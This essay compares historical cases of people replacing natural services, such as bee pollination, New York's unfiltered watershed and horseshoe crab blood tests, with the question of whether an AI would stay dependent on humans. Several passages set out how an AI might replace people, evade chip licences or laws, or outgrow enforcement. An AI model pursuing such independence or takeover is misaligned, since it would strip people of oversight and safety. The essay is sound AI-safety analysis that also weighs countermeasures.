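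Plant breeders can reduce the need for pollinators by developing varieties that fertilise themselves. Arabica coffee already fertilises itself, though bee visits can raise its yield by 15 to 50 percent. Some crops also need much less pollination than they usually get. Certain brassicas, a group that includes cabbage and rapeseed, reach their full yield with a quarter of the normal amount, while plants grown for hybrid seed need at least half.

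Robots were the least developed option for pollinating crops when researchers assessed them in the late 2010s. They were far less efficient than bees and seemed unlikely to become affordable. A robot has to find and touch many small flowers in the short time they are open. Someone also has to build and repair it, whereas bees pollinate while collecting nectar and reproduce on their own. Lee had similar doubts about humanoid robots.

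Despite these substitutes, farmers still depend heavily on wild bees. Kleijn, Winfree and colleagues (2015), in *Delivery of crop pollination services is an insufficient argument*, combined 90 studies of 1,394 crop fields on five continents. Wild bees added an average of $3,251 per hectare to the value of the crops studied and managed honeybees added $2,913, a difference well within the margin of error.

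The need for pollination protects very few kinds of bee. The researchers caught 73,649 wild bees on crop flowers. These belonged to 785 species, about an eighth of those known to live in the regions studied. Two percent of the known species made almost 80 percent of the visits. In the four countries with official lists of threatened bees, 44 percent of bee species were listed, but they made up only 0.3 percent of the bees on crops. A farmer could lose nearly every rare species with little effect on pollination.

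The useful species also survive well on intensively farmed land, and simple measures such as planting wildflowers made them about three times as common. A rare bee that needs undisturbed heath would gain little from a strip of flowers beside a field.

Farmers may have reason to keep more species as insurance. A species' largest contribution in any study was typically 16 times its average, so a bee that usually does little may be very important to one crop in one year. Kleijn and colleagues accept this for bees that can feed on crops. But many species cannot, and would be useless to farmers even if conditions changed. Insurance would therefore justify keeping more than 2 percent of bee species, but not all of them.

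### The bees of Finca Santa Fe

Ecologists measured the value of the bees at the Costa Rican coffee farm shortly before the farm cleared its coffee and the bees lost that value. For *Economic value of tropical forest to coffee production*, Ricketts, Daily and colleagues (2004) worked at Finca Santa Fe, a 1,065-hectare farm with several patches of forest along its edges. They chose coffee plants at different distances from the forest. On each plant, they dabbed extra pollen onto the flowers of some branches and left the flowers of others to the bees.

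Within about 800 metres of the forest, extra pollen made no improvement, so the bees were already doing enough. At about 1,500 metres, it increased the weight of the seeds by 8.3 percent and the share of flowers that set fruit by 11.5 percent. Together these raise the yield by about 21 percent. Ricketts and colleagues assumed that the forest's effect reached one kilometre and calculated what two patches, covering 157 hectares, were worth to the farm:

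480 hectares of coffee × 3.7 extra fanegas per hectare × $34.75 per fanega = $61,716 a year

A fanega is 200 litres of coffee berries, and the farm earned $34.75 from each one after paying for the harvest. The total was 7 percent of the farm's income, or about $393 per hectare of forest. That is more than the $151 a year that local land earned as cattle pasture but less than the $825 it earned under sugar cane.

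The value of the bees depended on the price of coffee. Harvesting a fanega cost $22, and the revenue left after that cost ranged from $25 to $43 between 2000 and 2003. The extra crop from the bees' pollination was therefore worth between about $44,000 and $76,000 a year. The lowest coffee price was 28 percent below the highest, which reduced the bees' value by 42 percent because the cost of harvesting stayed the same. If the price had fallen to $22 a fanega, the extra crop would have been worth nothing, even if the bees had pollinated just as well.

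In 2002, during the study, the farm's managers were already considering abandoning its northern part, and the ecologists had to move some of their work. Douglas McCauley, quoted in *The value of nature*, says the farm then planted pineapple, which does not need pollinators. Other growers in the region were doing the same. *Coffee Farming Families and Fair Trade in Costa Rica* describes frustrated farmers ripping out coffee trees, which would have been unthinkable fifteen years earlier, and some of them also turned to pineapple.

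Olschewski, Tscharntke and colleagues (2006), in *Economic evaluation of pollination services comparing coffee landscapes in Ecuador and Indonesia*, likewise report that falling coffee prices were forcing many growers to change how they used their land. They also found that forest was worth less for its pollination than as cropland, according to Shepherd's (2006) summary in *Articles -- economics of coffee pollination*. So in some places, even while farmers still grew coffee, pollination by bees was worth too little to justify keeping the forest.

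McCauley concluded that the value of the pollinators fell from $60,000 a year to zero. That was true for Finca Santa Fe, but several other coffee farms surrounded the same forest and presumably benefited from the bees too. Finca Santa Fe also did not own the two forest patches and had never paid their owners for pollination, so its change of crop took no income from the people who decided whether to keep the trees.

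### What the histories have in common

These cases suggest three patterns, though none fits every case. People may learn the full drawbacks of a substitute only after adopting it, a need can end because the goal has changed, and a useful supplier may survive only as a small remnant.

| Case | Costs became clear late? | Need ended without a substitute? | Small remnant enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil nitrogen | Yes | No | No |
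| Insect-eating birds | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Crop pollination in general | In part | No | Yes, for species |
| Finca Santa Fe | No substitute involved | Yes | Probably, while it grew coffee |

People who discovered the drawbacks of replacing an ecosystem service rarely went back to it. When the United States banned most uses of the insecticide DDT in 1972, farmers mainly turned to other insecticides, not to birds. By then they had machines, seeds and habits that suited spraying, and much of the harm still fell on other people. A careful AI might worry about making the same mistake, but one that discovered an unexpected drawback after replacing humanity would probably also try to improve its machines before it tried to restore people.

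The farm's need for bees ended quickly when its goal changed, because coffee was only one of several ways it could make money. The need for nitrogen is different because people cannot decide to stop eating protein. A need is more likely to last if it would arise under almost any goal. An AI will need electricity for nearly anything it does, so as long as only people can supply electricity, it will still need them if its plans change. But if it needs people only to collect a certain kind of data or mine a certain metal, a new design could quickly end that need.

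The evidence on remnants is strong for bees but does not apply to every service. Each extra tonne of natural nitrogen required more land, so a small remnant could never have fed a growing population. This need for land did not protect the clover fields for long, because it also made a substitute very attractive. A supplier may thus be vulnerable whether it is needed in small or large amounts. If a little of it is enough, need protects only a little of it. If a lot is necessary, its upkeep is high and the dependent party has more to gain by replacing it.

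A supplier is also less protected when many others can provide the same thing. In the early 1990s the drug company Merck paid $1 million for access to samples from Costa Rica's biodiversity institute, and conservationists hoped that the search for new medicines would save the rainforests. In an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, Simpson explains that it did not because drug companies could look for useful compounds in so many forests that no single hectare was worth much, and because chemists were inventing ever more alternatives. Merck gave its collection away in 2011. An AI that needed human labour would likewise have little reason to protect any one worker if many others could do the same job.

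### The quarrel over usefulness

Conservationists have argued about whether they should defend nature on the grounds that it is useful. McCauley wrote in *Nature* in 2006 that people who do so are "betting against human ingenuity", since the history of technology is largely one of finding artificial substitutes for natural things. He wanted them to protect nature for its own sake.

Reid, Mooney and colleagues (2006), in *Nature*, replied that conservationists had long relied on nature's intrinsic value and that this had been "manifestly insufficient", especially in the poorest regions, where survival often came first. Some had even used arguments from intrinsic value to keep local people from using their own forests and other resources. Reid and colleagues wanted to add arguments from usefulness to these older ones. Costanza likewise calls ecosystem services "one additional tool". He and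 his colleagues also denied that they were betting against ingenuity, because restoring a wetland to control floods takes ingenuity.

According to the blog Biopolitical (2006), McCauley answered by comparing nature to the roof of the Sistine Chapel, which keeps the rain out, though this is a small part of its value. The blogger agreed that nature's beauty and interest matter more than its practical uses but rejected McCauley's claim that its value is infinite. People have to choose which places to save, and they cannot do this if every place has infinite value.

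Kronenberg mostly sides with McCauley and adds that putting a price on a service can speed up its replacement, because inventors can see from a high price where a substitute would be profitable. He also cites a 1967 argument by the economist John Krutilla that technology keeps improving what people make, while nature's supply hardly grows. Substitutes therefore tend to improve relative to the original over time. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to be safe by being useful, because they have to keep up with every future competitor as well as current ones.

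Sagoff (2008), in *On the Economic Value of Ecosystem Services*, argues that moral, aesthetic and spiritual reasons are enough to justify conservation, and that putting prices on nature only confuses the matter. In one of his examples, fast-growing tree plantations now undersell wild forests, and International Paper decided in 2004 to sell 5.1 million acres of American timberland. One of the company's vice presidents said that its forests were "worth a lot more to other people than they are to us". A million acres were preserved after the company no longer needed them, because conservation groups cared about the forests and arranged their protection.

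The history of economic ornithology partly supports both sides. The argument from usefulness failed once farmers had pesticides, as McCauley would expect. But it had already helped end the bounties on birds, and it lasted about half a century, during which other reasons to protect birds gained support. An AI's temporary need for people could likewise give them time to build something more lasting, but the AI would have to acquire some other reason to spare them before the need ended.

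### Replacements are easier to remember

All these examples come from a biased sample. Synthetic fertiliser changed the world and has famous inventors, so historians write about it. They rarely write about ecosystem services that continued as usual, such as wild bees pollinating beans.

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this could be. Suppose people relied on 100 natural services in 1850 and have since replaced 10 of them. Historians write about 9 of the 10 replacements but only 3 of the 90 services that continued. A reader who found these 12 histories might conclude that people replace three quarters of the services they depend on, when the true figure is a tenth.

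Sagoff's account of prices helps explain why continued dependence attracts so little attention. He notes that wind pollinates wheat, rice and maize, and farmers pay nothing for it because they already have all they need. Dung beetles also clear cattle droppings from pastures for free. Sagoff writes that price measures scarcity, not dependency. A natural service may therefore appear in a farmer's accounts only after it becomes scarce and he starts paying for a replacement.

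Even for pollination, farmers have replaced less than many people think. *Risks of large-scale use of systemic insecticides to ecosystem functioning and services* reports an estimate that managed honeybees pollinate at most about a third of crops in the United Kingdom. Wild insects contribute substantially to pollinating the rest. According to *An update of the Worldwide Integrated Assessment (WIA) on systemic insecticides*, 87 major food crops depend on animal pollination and make up 35 percent of the world's crop volume. Many of these crops, like coffee, would still produce something without pollinators, so losing pollinators would not eliminate a third of all food.

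The bias can also mislead in the other direction. Crops are still pollinated by wind, but this does not prove that farmers could not replace it, because they have never tried. They have had no reason to, since wind is free. An AI may have a reason to replace the people it depends on, because they can switch it off.

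## Dependences that lasted, and what held them in place

People still breathe air that plants and algae renew, New Yorkers drink mostly unfiltered water from mountain reservoirs, and drug companies test injections with horseshoe crab blood. These dependences have lasted for different reasons, and an AI able to plan and build could escape some much more easily than others.

### No working substitute

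In September 1991, eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a glass and steel building in the Arizona desert, for two years. It covered a little over a hectare and contained a farm, a rainforest, a savanna, a marsh, a desert and a small ocean with a coral reef. Electricity and information came in from outside, but the plants, animals and microbes inside were supposed to supply the crew's food and renew their air and water. The building exchanged less than 10 percent of its air with the outside each year.

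Over the first 16 months, oxygen fell from 20.9 percent of the air to about 14 percent, an average drop of 140 parts per million a day. For the crew this was like living at an altitude of roughly 4,000 metres, and in January 1993 the managers had to pump in oxygen.

The designers had filled the farm with rich soil, whose microbes used up oxygen and released carbon dioxide faster than the plants could reverse the process. Bare concrete inside the building absorbed much of the carbon dioxide and trapped the oxygen in it, which made the build-up smaller and less obvious than it would otherwise have been. *BIO2 Scientific and Engineering Accomplishments 1991-1993* (Biosphere Foundation, 2014) reports that carbon dioxide still rose and fell by as much as 1,000 parts per million within a day and reached 4,500 in winter. The level outside was about 355.

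Nelson, one of the eight crew members, and his co-authors explain that a sealed system like Biosphere 2 is tiny compared with the Earth and has very different proportions of soil, air, living matter and ocean. The Earth's huge stores of air and water absorb imbalances that would upset a sealed building within months. Biosphere 2 also lost all its pollinating insects and 19 of its 25 vertebrate species, the ecologists Joel Cohen and David Tilman reported in *Science* in 1996. They concluded that nobody yet knew how to engineer a system that does for people what natural ecosystems do for free.

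The International Space Station relies on machines instead of forests, and its crews still need regular deliveries from Earth. NASA announced in 2023 that the station could recover 98 percent of the water its crew use, including water from sweat and urine. Oxygen is harder. One machine splits water into oxygen and hydrogen, and another combines the hydrogen with the carbon dioxide that the crew breathe out:

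2H₂O → O₂ + 2H₂

CO₂ + 4H₂ → CH₄ + 2H₂O

Making one molecule of oxygen yields two molecules of hydrogen, but recycling one molecule of carbon dioxide takes four molecules of hydrogen. The station can therefore recycle only about half of the carbon dioxide, and it vents the resulting methane into space. The crew's food and the spare parts for the machines come from Earth.

An AI does not breathe, so it would not need any of this for itself. But an AI that wanted to live without people would, like the builders of Biosphere 2, have to replace a large system whose parts depend on one another in ways nobody has fully mapped. Biosphere 2 failed partly because no one had considered how its concrete would affect the air supply. A machine economy might similarly fail because of some job no one had listed.

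If Biosphere 2 had leaked like an ordinary building, fresh air would have hidden the loss of oxygen, and the designers might have believed that their system worked. An AI testing its independence would have the same problem if human technicians were still fixing occasional faults. It would need to run without human help for years to find out which parts wear out slowly.

This kind of dependence can still end. Engineers sealed the concrete before a second crew entered in March 1994, though a management dispute cut that mission short after six months. Few people have tried to build another Biosphere 2, because the Earth's air is free. The lack of a substitute after three decades is therefore only weak evidence that one is impossible.

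### A cheaper supplier and a rule

New York City could replace most of what forests do for its water but has chosen not to. About 90 percent of its supply comes from the Catskill and Delaware systems, whose reservoirs lie in wooded hills up to 125 miles away. The rest comes from the older, closer Croton system.

In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered every city that used surface water either to filter it or to meet stricter standards for the quality of the source. New York got its first filtration waiver for its Catskill-Delaware water in 1993. The city did not apply for a waiver for its Croton water because it did not think that water could meet the standards, according to *The Future of Filtration Avoidance* (2026), a report by the city's Department of Environmental Protection.

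| | Catskill-Delaware | Croton |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the city's water | About 90% | About 10% |
| Waiver | Since 1993 | City did not apply |
| Main expense | $2.9 billion spent or committed on protection since the mid-1990s | $3.2 billion for a filtration plant |
| Filtration plant | Early design only | In use since 2015 |

The protection money has paid for land, repairs to more than 7,100 septic systems, upgrades to sewage works and help for farmers in keeping manure out of streams. Filtration would be much more expensive. Circle of Blue's *After More Than Two Decades, Landmark New York City Watershed Protection Plan* puts the price of a Catskill-Delaware plant at up to $10 billion, plus several hundred million dollars a year to run it. In the late 2000s, the city's Independent Budget Office collected official estimates of $6 billion to $10 billion.

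Even $10 billion may be too low. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Department of Environmental Protection's Oversight of Costs* found that in 2003 the city expected the Croton plant to cost $992 million, but by February 2009 it had awarded contracts worth $2.13 billion. Circle of Blue's *Big Water Projects in the Big Apple* puts the cost at $3.2 billion. The plant can treat 290 million gallons a day, so that is about $11 million per million gallons of daily capacity. At that rate, a plant for the 900 million gallons that the Catskill-Delaware system supplies on an average day would cost $9.9 billion, without allowing for inflation or days of high demand.

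If the city borrowed $10 billion at 5 percent interest and spent $300 million a year running the plant, filtration would cost roughly $800 million a year. Protecting the watershed has cost about $100 million a year. The true gap is smaller because the city also pays to disinfect the unfiltered water with chlorine and ultraviolet light, and sometimes to add a chemical that makes mud settle.

The low cost of protection does not fully explain why the city protects the land. Without the rule, the city could have saved money by neither filtering the water nor doing much more for the watershed, and it had already supplied unfiltered water for almost 150 years. The rule removed that option. New York State's health department enforces the rule through the waiver, which it issues in consultation with the EPA, according to its *New York City Filtration Avoidance Determination* (2022).

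But the same rule could end the arrangement. Over six months, no more than 10 percent of source-water samples may contain more than 20 colonies of faecal bacteria per 100 millilitres. After two hurricanes in 2011, 8.7 percent of the Delaware samples contained more than that. One violation can lead to an order to install filters within 18 months. The forest might still clean the water as well as before, but it would no longer save the city the price of a filtration plant.

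NRDC's *New Filtration Waiver Poses Challenges for NYC Water Supply* lists Seattle, Portland, San Francisco and Boston as the other big American cities with waivers. Portland has since begun building a filtration plant, after repeatedly finding the parasite *Cryptosporidium* in its water.

New York's current waiver lasts until 2027. In April 2026 the city began formal talks on another ten years, according to NYC DEP's *Leading Scientists say New York City On Track to Continue Unfiltered High* (2026), and 11 outside experts agreed that avoiding filtration was still a sound strategy. Yet NYC DEP thinks it "more and more likely" that the city will have to filter this water one day. Its main worry is the chemicals that form when chlorine reacts with rotting leaves and other organic matter. Heavier storms wash more of this matter into the reservoirs, and the EPA may soon require more chlorine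 in the pipes. Levels of one group of these chemicals exceeded a federal limit in late 2021 and early 2022, though not the limit tied directly to the waiver.

The city is meanwhile spending heavily on infrastructure for its unfiltered supply. *NYC DEP seeks zoning variances from Mount Pleasant in $1.9B water project* (Katz, 2026) reports that the city plans a two-mile tunnel from a reservoir to its ultraviolet plant, and that in November a local zoning board asked for more information before deciding on permits. The waiver also requires the city to keep designing a filtration plant. Similarly, an AI that found people useful might keep them working while it designed their replacements.

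New York City protects only the parts of nature that keep its water clean. Waterbirds were adding faecal bacteria to the reservoir nearest the city, so since 1993 the city has run a programme to keep them away. NYC DEP says it could not meet the bacterial standard otherwise. An AI that kept people because they were cheaper than robots might also remove any who got in the way.

If people really were cheaper than robots, an AI would keep depending on them whether or not anyone enforced it, but only until robots became cheaper. The waiver depends on a state government that can give orders to the city, and nothing would have that kind of authority over an AI that had become stronger than every government.

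### Approval and habit

Bacteria leave behind poisons called endotoxins, which can cause fever and death if they get into an injection. Blood cells from horseshoe crabs react to tiny amounts of endotoxin, so companies use the cells to test vaccines, injected drugs and medical implants. To get the cells, they catch the crabs, drain some of their blood and usually return them to the sea alive.

Chemists can now make the key ingredient, a protein called factor C, without crabs. HERBIVORE CLUB (2026), in *Medicine Does Not Need Horseshoe Crab Blood Anymore*, says the synthetic version dates from the 1990s and was on sale by the mid-2000s. This is a campaigning blog, but its dates fit the rest of the history. European standards accepted the synthetic tests first, and the tests have been in the standards for pharmaceutical water since 2023, according to GMP-Compliance's *USP follows the 3R Principle*.

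American drug makers had less reason to switch. The US Pharmacopeia (USP), which publishes the country's standards for medicines, had a chapter on the crab-blood test but none on the synthetic ones, so a company could use a synthetic test only if it proved to regulators that the results were as good. The crab test worked and regulators trusted it, and a mistake with a new test could delay a drug or harm a patient.

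This changed only partly in 2025. In July 2024, the committee responsible approved a new chapter on how to use two kinds of synthetic test. The chapter was due to become official in May 2025 (USP, *Chapter for endotoxin testing using non-animal derived reagents published for early adoption*, 2024). But USP presents these tests as additional to the crab-blood test, and says companies already using crab blood "can continue to do so" (quoted in PharmTech, 2024).

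A year after the chapter took effect, Miller (2026), a microbiology manager at a testing company, was still advising firms to check which validation and comparison studies they would need before switching. Suppose a company makes 200 products and has to spend $50,000 on each to prove that the synthetic test works. Switching would cost $10 million. If it saved $500,000 a year, the company would need 20 years to recover the money, so it might use the synthetic test for new drugs and keep crab blood for old ones.

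Regulators have not forced a switch to nonanimal tests. The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, which campaigns against animal testing, criticised one change to federal guidance as a missed opportunity (*FDA Endotoxin Testing Update Falls Short for Nonanimal Methods*). It welcomed a joint effort by American and foreign regulators, however (*FDA Announces International Progress in Replacing Horseshoe Crab Testing*).

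It is unclear how much the crabs gain or lose from being needed. The companies have an interest in healthy crab populations, but catching and bleeding the crabs kills some of them. In a letter collected by ASMFC (2024), the commission that manages fisheries along the American Atlantic coast, a conservation group doubts that the new chapter will help crabs much worldwide. The three Asian species are losing their habitat and are being fished without control, and a new drug test does not address either problem.

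Habit and the need for regulatory approval have kept this dependence going for about two decades after a substitute went on sale. An AI might also have habits, since a careful one would trust a human repair crew with a forty-year record more than an untried robot. But it could run many trials at once and would not have to persuade a separate regulator, so it would probably need far less than twenty years to switch.

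### Losing the ability to live alone

Some species cannot survive without a partner. Aphids feed on plant sap, which lacks several of the amino acids that animals need to make protein. Bacteria called *Buchnera* live inside special cells in the aphid and make the missing amino acids. If researchers kill the bacteria with antibiotics, the aphids grow poorly and have few or no young. *Buchnera* cannot live outside aphids. The partnership is probably more than 150 million years old.

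Partners can become this dependent even if neither benefits from the dependence itself. Suppose a random mutation destroys an insect's gene for making a nutrient. The mutation would kill an insect living without bacteria, but if the insect's bacteria already supply the nutrient, the mutation does no harm and may spread. After many such losses, the insect cannot become independent again, because several lost genes would have to return at once.

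The bacteria have lost even more. *Buchnera* has about 640,000 letters of DNA, while its relative *E. coli* has about 4.6 million. Mitochondria, which provide most of the energy in human cells, descend from bacteria that moved into another cell more than a billion years ago. In humans they now carry only 37 genes, and the cell's nucleus holds the instructions for more than 1,000 other proteins they use. Mitochondria have been very successful at surviving, but they no longer control much, and people who hope an AI will preserve them because it needs them presumably want more than survival.

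Even these partnerships sometimes end. In 2016 Anna Karnkowska and colleagues reported in *Current Biology* that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, had no mitochondria at all. Its ancestors had lived where there was little oxygen, so they got little energy from mitochondria. They still needed mitochondria to help make iron-sulphur clusters, until they picked up bacterial genes that let them make the clusters without mitochondria. Some aphids have also lost *Buchnera* and rely on a fungus instead.

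Most plants trade sugar for minerals with fungi in their roots, a partnership more than 350 million years old. In *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown* (2018), Gijsbert Werner and colleagues reconstructed its history from data on thousands of species and estimated that plants had abandoned it about 25 times. Those that did usually had another way to get minerals, such as a different root partner or eating insects.

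In *Mutualisms Are Not on the Verge of Breakdown* (2017), Megan Frederickson argued that there was little evidence for biologists' long-held suspicion that cheating was the main danger to such partnerships. If she and Werner are right, a partner can be reliable for millions of years and still be replaced when something else can do its job.

An AI would be much less trapped than an aphid, because an engineer can restore five lost functions at once, which evolution cannot plan to do with five lost genes. People, however, might become unable to live without AI. Young people might stop training as doctors or electricians because they expect AI to take those jobs, and then there may be no one left to do the work if the AI stops helping.

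### Emerson on power and dependence

The American sociologist Richard Emerson described what such one-sided dependence does to power in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). In his account, A's dependence on B increases with how much A wants something B controls, and decreases with how easily A can get it elsewhere. B's power over A is equal to A's dependence on B:

power of B over A = dependence of A on B

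Suppose a village has one well, and its owner needs the villagers to harvest his crops, so each side has power over the other. If the villagers dig a second well, the owner loses most of his power, even though his water is as good as before and he still needs help with the harvest. If he buys a harvesting machine instead, he becomes more powerful without having any more water.

Emerson thought that unequal relationships tend to change, and identified four changes that can reduce the imbalance. The weaker party can want less, find other suppliers, join with others so that the stronger party has fewer alternatives, or give the stronger party something extra that it values, such as status. People dealing with an AI could try all four. They could avoid relying on it, keep their own power stations and farms, organise so that it could not play one group against another, and try to make themselves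 valuable to it in new ways.

But the AI could look for alternatives too, and each new robot would reduce people's remaining power. Emerson's theory therefore gives little reason to expect a balance to last when one side can build alternatives faster than the other.

### Keeping a dependence on purpose

People could try to prevent this by deliberately making AI depend on them. Biologists have already done something similar with bacteria. In 2015 *Recoded organisms engineered to depend on synthetic amino acids*, by Alexis Rovner and colleagues, described a strain of *E. coli* whose essential proteins worked only with an amino acid that does not occur in nature. The bacteria died without it, and the researchers found no exceptions among the roughly 100 billion cells they grew.

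The method works because the bacteria would need several unlikely mutations at once and cannot search for them. An AI could study its own design, work out what it was missing and make it.

A rough equivalent for AI is a chip that stops working properly unless it receives a new licence from time to time. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the think tank RAND considered such chips in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), though for export controls rather than for restraining a misaligned AI. The lock might restrain an AI that relied on these chips. But it would make the AI depend on whoever issued the licences, not on humanity in general, and it would stop working once the AI could make chips without locks.

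Laws could reserve certain jobs for people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain why this would be difficult even if no AI rebelled. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because these institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, while governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police who will obey him. If AI takes over these roles, voters and consumers may keep their formal rights but lose the influence that came from being needed.

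Competition would push companies and countries in this direction. A company that makes people approve every decision may lose customers to one that lets AI decide in seconds. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size. One reserves important jobs for people and grows by 2 percent a year, while the other does not and grows by 5 percent. After 30 years the first country has about 30 percent of their combined output, and after 100 years about 5 percent. The first country may still be richer than it was, but it will struggle to defend itself or insist that others follow its rules.

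Kulveit and colleagues discuss laws that require human oversight, taxes on AI profits and limits on what AI can own. They expect these measures to serve "mostly as stopgaps". The more a rule reduces output, the more companies gain by evading it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind. Paying people from taxes on AI would also make them depend on the state at the same time as the state stopped depending on them.

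Their comparison is with states that live on oil money and therefore need less from their citizens. The evidence on such states is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods, in some cases from before they had oil, and found that oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. This suggests that institutions can outlast the need that helped to create them. But Norway still relies on people to staff its army, courts and ministries, so its example does not show what happens when a state needs nobody.

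*The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) proposes ways to keep human work useful without forbidding automation. It recommends developing AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and spreading control of AI widely so that ordinary people keep some economic power. Companies would use such tools willingly, so they would have much less incentive to cheat than under a ban on automation. The approach would help only while a person with an AI produced more than the AI alone, which is no longer the case in chess.

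A different proposal is to give everyone a loyal AI. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that could represent people's interests in negotiations too fast or complicated for humans to follow. If the delegates were loyal, people might keep power without being useful. This protection would come from the delegates' goals, so it would not help if the AIs were misaligned.

### Who enforces it

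The mechanisms that sustain a dependence differ in what would have to change for it to end. Some rest on facts about the world, some on limits of the dependent party, and others on a third party that enforces a rule. A single case can involve more than one mechanism.

| Mechanism | What it rests on | How an AI might escape |
|---|---|---|
| No substitute for a whole living system | A fact about the world, and ignorance of how to replace it | Years of sealed trials |
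| A watershed that costs less than a filtration plant | A fact about costs | Cheaper machines |
| The filtration waiver and the approval of drug tests | An outside enforcer | Becoming stronger than the enforcer |
| Habit and the expense of proving that a new test works | The dependent party's limits | Faster testing |
| Lost genes in aphids and engineered bacteria | The dependent party's limits | Redesigning itself |
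| Jobs reserved for people and licences for chips | An outside enforcer | Evasion, coercion or its own chip plants |

Facts about the world hold a dependence in place most firmly, because they apply to an AI however powerful it becomes. An AI will always need energy, but no known law of nature requires a human to run the generator. People are necessary today because of what machines can't do and how much they cost, and engineers are working to change both.

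The AI's own limits could last for a while, particularly if it did not know what it was missing, but they would probably shrink as it became more capable. In Lo and Zhao's model, even a modest ability to repair itself could remove the AI's incentive to help people.

Outside enforcement is the only one of these that people could deliberately strengthen, and it would work best while AI was still weak. Governments can inspect factories, control the supply of chips and shut down companies that break the rules. If an AI became stronger than all governments together, they could no longer make it obey a law that reserved jobs for people.

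Other AIs might enforce the rules instead, but if they had no use for people either, they might prefer to divide people's land and energy among themselves.

An AI could also agree to keep needing people, perhaps by giving them a part of its supply chain that it promised never to copy. Kulveit and colleagues note a related worry from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that people might become too weak to defend their property rights. If so, they would also be too weak to enforce this promise.

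Enforcement therefore has to begin earlier, with the substitutes for human labor. Governments could limit how many robots, mines and chip plants can operate without people, and check that nobody has secretly joined them into a complete supply chain. They would have to give up some of the cheapest production, and every major country would have to take part or be unable to avoid inspection. This would be easier than controlling an AI that was already self-sufficient, because until then people could still cut off its power.
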